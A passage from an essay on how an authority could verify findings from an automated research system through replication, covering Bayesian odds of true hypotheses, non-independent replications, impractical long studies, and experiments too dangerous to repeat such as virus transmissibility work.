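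The quality of the system still affects how much replication a claim needs. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, each test that a hypothesis passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The table shows how repeated passes change these odds for two systems.

| Passes, including the original experiment | One hypothesis in ten is true | One in a hundred is true |
|---|---|---|
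| 1 | 64% | 14% |
| 2 | 97% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% |

An authority that knows nothing about the system can set a stricter standard. Passing one replication with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise the probability from 14% to 99%. Each replication would need a little over twice as much data as the original experiment, but only about 57 of the 1,000 compounds pass the first test, so replicating all of them would increase the data needed for the whole search by only about an eighth.

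These calculations assume that the replications are independent. If 20 laboratories try to repeat a false finding and only the successful one publishes, the original problem returns. A laboratory that borrows the system's software may repeat its errors, and one that buys from the same contaminated batch of a compound may see the same false effect. Real effects are also likely to be smaller than first reported, because a search that keeps the strongest results tends to keep overestimates. Replicators may therefore need more data than the original experiment suggests.

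Replication is often impractical. Repeating a study that found a drug prevents heart disease over 20 years takes another 20 years. Checking a claim about how a large language model behaves after a certain kind of training may require training another model. Even when replication needs little computing, it may need a lot of experts' time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed specialists who would spend days on the review. An open-ended system could write papers much faster than specialists can check them, so an authority would have to reserve replication for claims that somebody wants to act on and treat the rest as unconfirmed.

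Some experiments are too dangerous to repeat. Sheth and colleagues mention discoveries that could help people make dangerous biological agents. Suppose a system reports that a small mutation allows an animal virus to spread between people. To replicate this directly, another laboratory would have to make the virus again, creating another chance for it to escape. Researchers might be able to test part of the claim safely, for example by checking whether a harmless fragment of the virus attaches to human cells. For the rest, the authority would have to rely on records of the original experiment. It would have to require a registered hypothesis and an independent observer before allowing the experiment to begin, because neither can be added afterward.
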